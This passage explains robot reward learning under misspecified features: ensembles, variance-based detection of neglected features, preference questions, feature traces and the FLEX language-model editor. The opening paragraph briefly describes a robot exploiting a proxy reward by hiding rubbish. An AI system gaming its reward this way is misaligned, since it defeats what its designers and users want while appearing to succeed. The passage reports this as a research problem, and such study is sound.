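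The ensemble may also become less helpful as the robot trains. Its networks learn to predict an action's proxy reward, not its true reward. If the robot keeps hiding rubbish, it gathers plenty of data about the proxy reward for doing so, and the networks' predictions should converge. They would then differ least on the behaviour the robot has learned to use to exploit the proxy. The annotators' ratings do not necessarily solve this, because Singha's formulation treats them as noisy samples of the proxy reward. The spread of the ratings shows how noisy they are, but their average can still be wrong.

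Singha used three simulated annotators, so the results also depend on whether real people would disagree in the same places. A harder test would be the feeding robot from Tien and colleagues' experiments, whose reward network had no information about the food. Every network in an ensemble of this kind would lack that information, and an experiment could measure whether the networks disagreed about the spilled food at all.

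## Robots that ask about features they lack or were not shown

If every network in an ensemble lacks information about the food, the ensemble cannot supply it, but a person watching the feeding robot could point out the spill in one sentence. What a robot should ask for depends on what is wrong. The robot may have the right feature but poor evidence about its weight, as when someone demonstrates a task without attending to the laptop. Or it may lack the feature, like the arm that could not represent a preference for staying near the table.

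More demonstrations of the same kind may not help in either case. Someone who neglected the laptop in ten demonstrations may well neglect it in the next ten. In the table case, the person may hold the cup at exactly the right height every time, but no weights on the robot's features can express that preference, so only this case requires a larger set of features.

A low β helps distinguish the two cases. When the table feature is missing, β is usually low for every objective. An objective that ignores the laptop, however, can explain the laptop demonstrations well, so β stays high. A robot that monitors only β will therefore tend to overlook neglected features, and it needs a different signal to find them.

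### Measuring what a person neglected

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues use the variation between demonstrations as that signal. A feature that a person attends to varies little from one demonstration to the next, while a neglected one varies widely. For n demonstrations, the robot computes the variance of each feature i:

$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\Phi_i(x_j)-\bar\Phi_i\big)^2$$

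where Φᵢ(xⱼ) is the feature's total along demonstration j and Φ̄ᵢ is the average of those totals.

No single cut-off would suit every feature, because some vary more than others even when people attend to them. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate people who attend to every possible combination of features, which makes 16 combinations for four features. They generate 20 demonstrations for each combination, repeatedly draw 10 of them and compute the variances. This gives two reference curves for each feature, one for people who attended to it and one for people who did not. The probability that U is the set of neglected features is then

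$$P(U \mid s^2) \propto P(U)\prod_{i\in U}P(s_i^2 \mid \text{neglected})\prod_{i\notin U}P(s_i^2 \mid \text{attended})$$

Suppose the laptop's variance is six times as probable on its "neglected" curve as on its "attended" curve, and the variances of three other features are each five times as probable on their "attended" curves. If all sets start out equally likely, the most probable one contains only the laptop. Its probability is about 50%, because the robot could be wrong about any of the four features. The robot acts on the most probable set, whatever its probability.

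Ten demonstrations also give only a rough estimate of a variance. If a feature's values follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimate is about 47% of the variance, so the robot can reliably detect only large differences in variance. Variance depends on the scene too. If the laptop always stood in a far corner, its distance from the cup might hardly change even if the person ignored it, and the robot could wrongly conclude that the person had taught this feature well.

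A feature can also vary because the person is indifferent to it. To avoid pointless questions, Merker and colleagues use a language model to remove features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task. The robot then tells the person which of the remaining features it is uncertain about and asks for demonstrations that focus on them.

For the old demonstrations, the robot assumes a low β on the neglected features and a high β on the rest, and for the new ones it does the reverse. It then no longer treats the old scatter around the laptop as evidence that the laptop feature is unimportant to the person. If she now lets the cup tilt while she concentrates on the laptop, the robot does not mistake that for indifference to tilting.

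### Targeted demonstrations in simulation and on a real arm

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The four features were distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the angle of the cup. A simulated person gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. When one feature was neglected, the robot learned a better reward than robots that asked about random features, and nearly as good a reward as a robot that knew the right feature to ask about. When two were neglected, it still did better than robots that asked at random, by an amount that depended on the pair.

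The simulated people ignored neglected features completely, and the reference curves came from simulated people of the same kind. The test therefore does not show how well the robot would diagnose a real person who pays a feature some attention but not enough.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Each gave three demonstrations in each of two tasks, under three kinds of request. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed the movement it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues scored the learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The new demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it first showed its movement (p < 0.001 for both comparisons with the named feature).

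Most of this difference comes from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. It used different values of β for old and new demonstrations only after naming a feature, because only then could it assume what people were attending to. When the researchers treated those demonstrations like all the others, the score fell by 0.017. When they used the different values of β for all three kinds of request, the scores no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183). It is therefore unclear how much more informative the movements themselves became when the robot named a feature.

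When the robot named the cup's distance from the laptop as the feature it was asking about, people kept the cup hardly any further away on average (0.380, against 0.378 without guidance), but the standard deviation between people rose from 0.062 to 0.137. They knew which feature the robot was asking about but not what it needed to learn about it. Some kept the cup at what they thought was a safe working distance, while others moved it as far away as they could.

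The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results do not show how often its diagnosis would be correct. The researchers also told participants that all four features mattered. A person who did not care about the laptop would have had no simple way to say so. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could ask whether a feature matters before it requests demonstrations.

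### Choosing between two movements

In October 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* used the same diagnosis to choose questions that are easier to answer. The robot shows the person two movements and asks which she prefers, instead of asking for another demonstration. Merker and colleagues start with the posterior from her demonstrations, flatten it over the weights of neglected features, and pull the weights of apparently irrelevant features towards zero. They keep what the demonstrations showed about the other features.

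The robot then picks the pair of movements whose answer q should reduce its uncertainty the most:

$$I(\theta; q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(\theta \mid q)\big]$$

Here H is the entropy of the belief about the weights. Suppose half the probability is on objectives under which she would choose movement A 95% of the time, and half is on objectives under which she would choose B 95% of the time. Her answer would provide about 0.71 bits of information. If every plausible objective gave A a 95% chance, her answer would provide no information, because neither reply would change the belief. Making the belief flat over the weights of the neglected features therefore directs the questions towards those features automatically.

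In two simulated scenes, the average reward was 13.0% higher after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten, than with a standard method that started from the uncorrected posterior. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the arm carried a sharp utensil near a stove and a person.

When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse position. When one feature was neglected and the robot named it in every question, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then declined, because the answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

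Twelve people answered ten questions in each of two simulated coffee tasks. Correcting the belief and naming the feature each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). People also found the questions easier when the robot named the feature. But the initial demonstrations came from a simulated person, and the robot received the correct diagnosis, so this study did not test the diagnosis either.

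### When the candidate list is incomplete

Both methods assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. If distance from the table is not on the list, the robot cannot calculate that feature's variance or name it in a request.

Preference questions make a missing feature harder to detect. If none of the robot's candidate objectives includes height above the table, they all predict a 50% chance of either answer when two movements differ only in height. The expected information is zero, so the robot never chooses the question that would expose the omission. It may instead show two movements that differ in both height and distance from the laptop, and then mistake a preference about height for one about distance from the laptop. Asking the person to focus on the laptop reduces that risk but also discourages her from expressing preferences about features the robot lacks.

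Both methods also set β in advance instead of estimating how well the best objective fits. A robot could add the flag rule that Bobu and colleagues proposed for demonstrations, and treat a low β as a sign of missing features and a high variance as a sign of neglected ones. None of these studies tested this combination.

### Teaching a new feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that none of the robot's features explains a person's push. The robot then stops learning from that push and asks the person to teach the missing feature. She does this with feature traces, which are movements from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she puts the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and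 from different heights.

A trace is not a demonstration of the task. It shows the robot places that a good demonstration would avoid, such as directly above the laptop, and it concerns one feature at a time. The person does not have to give any numbers either. The robot assumes that the feature falls along each trace, and it trains a neural network φ to put pairs of moments in the right order. The probability that moment s has a higher value than a later moment s′ is

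$$P\big(\phi(s)>\phi(s')\big)=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

A trace of 39 moments, the average length in one experiment, contains 741 such pairs, so ten traces supply more than 7,000. The pairs overlap heavily and provide much less information than 7,000 independent judgements would, but collecting them takes only ten short movements. Training also encourages the feature to have the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and uses the earlier push it could not explain to adjust that weight.

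The researchers tested this on three tasks in which the robot lacked one feature, and compared it with the network that learned the whole reward from up to ten expert demonstrations. The reward learned from an equal number of expert traces was always closer to the true one, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded moments. Twelve people with technical backgrounds later taught three features each in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. These features were much closer to the true ones than those of an untrained network, and their errors did not differ significantly from an expert's (p = 0.0964).

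The researchers in that study told participants which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed the arm presumably knows what bothered her, but she may not be able to turn it into a trace. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort, for example, may be too abstract to teach this way. Their experiments measured how well the robot learned a feature, but not how often a low β would start a lesson at the right time.

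A new feature can be part of many objectives, unlike the whole new intents that the shared-control arm learned. In the 2022 journal version, Bobu and colleagues point out that a finite set of features limits the rewards a robot can learn, however flexibly it combines them. Similarly, the raw measurements a network receives limit the features it can learn. A network that receives only the positions of joints and objects cannot learn a feature that depends on how hot the coffee is.

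Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data, so they gave it only one kind of measurement at a time. In a home, someone would have to know which kind was needed to learn the missing feature.

### Changing the feature list in words

A person can often name a missing feature faster than teach it by moving the robot's arm. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to turn spoken or typed corrections into changes to the feature list. FLEX then sets the feature weights from demonstrations.

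When someone says not to spill coffee on her laptop, the model first checks whether its existing features cover the correction. This check serves the same purpose as β does for a push. If the features don't cover it, the model proposes a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it. It may then widen the feature to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant.

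In seven simulated navigation problems that needed different combinations of these edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A system that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Requesting a new list from the language model in a single step scored between 0.64 and 0.99.

In 105 separate trials of each step, the model made a wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when widening and 3.8% when removing. If the errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would include at least one wrong edit. Not every error would affect the robot's behaviour, and a later correction could repair some.

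Twelve people also typed five corrections in each task for a simulated arm. They thought FLEX understood their intentions better than the system that could only add features (p = 0.006) or one that could only remove them from a long initial list (p = 0.031). The researchers told them which preferences to teach and showed them the ideal movement each time.

A lack of corrections is weak evidence that the robot's list of features is complete. In one stage of these tasks, the robot has learned to avoid a laptop, and a phone lies right next to it. Avoiding the laptop also keeps the robot away from the phone, so the person sees nothing to correct. When someone takes the laptop away, the robot carries the coffee over the phone. The same thing happened with the arm that avoided a person's body only because it was avoiding the laptop. A robot that waits for corrections will not learn about the phone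 until the scene changes.

### Whether a language model removes misspecification

A language model can suggest features that a designer forgot, and FLEX can extend its list of features after a person objects. This is an advantage over an arm with three fixed features. But the robot can still represent a feature only if the model proposes it and the robot can compute it from its description of the scene.

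The prompts in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* restrict the model to objects and properties from a written list. The list describes one bowl as wooden, lightweight, round and a piece of dishware. Suppose a user tells the robot to be careful with the bowl because it was a gift from her grandmother. The model could add distance from the bowl as a feature. It could also extend this to all dishware, which would be wrong, but not to her other family heirlooms, because no property on the list identifies them.

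Both robots are also limited by the model's assumptions about a typical person. In both studies by Merker and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to label a feature irrelevant if its effect on the task is unclear. For example, an apple counted as irrelevant when the robot carried coffee. If a user did care about the apple, the robot that requests demonstrations would never ask about it, because the model had already removed it. The robot that asks about preferences would start with a weight near zero on the apple, which it could correct through ordinary questions but not through questions that tell the user to focus on something else.

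Misspecification can therefore now come from the model's proposals and the description of the scene instead of the designer's list. The model's list will probably be better for common preferences. The FLEX paper acknowledges that its method handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. The tests used preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics and a lit candle away from paper, which a language model is likely to guess. A harder test would let people teach their own unusual preferences and count how often the right feature appeared on the model's list.

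### The price of a question

Answering a robot's questions takes time and effort, and the amount depends on the kind of answer. In the study on the real arm, each demonstration took about 15 to 17 seconds, and people rated its physical demand at 31.7 out of 100 when the robot named the feature. For preference questions that named the feature, Merker and colleagues found a physical demand of only 3.8 (p = 0.002). The overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.205), and the two groups consisted of different people. Preference questions take little physical effort to answer, but adding a feature requires another kind of answer, such as ten feature traces or a typed correction.

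A robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing, but it repeats its original mistake, and the person has to push again on the next trip. Stopping prevents that mistake but leaves the task unfinished. This may be sensible if the arm is about to carry coffee over a laptop, but a robot that stopped after every clumsy push would be almost useless.

None of these experiments compared the three responses directly, but an example with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a lesson takes three minutes, an uncorrected mistake adds 10 seconds to every trip, and 30% of low values of β come from a missing feature. A lesson after every low β would save an average of 3 seconds per trip, so it would take 60 trips to make up the three minutes. Suppose instead that the robot first spent five seconds asking whether it had missed something, and began a lesson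 only when the answer was yes. If the person always answered correctly, the average time spent would fall to 59 seconds, which would take about 20 trips to make up. If the mistake could ruin a laptop, even one trip might justify the lesson, and the robot should stop until it has an answer.
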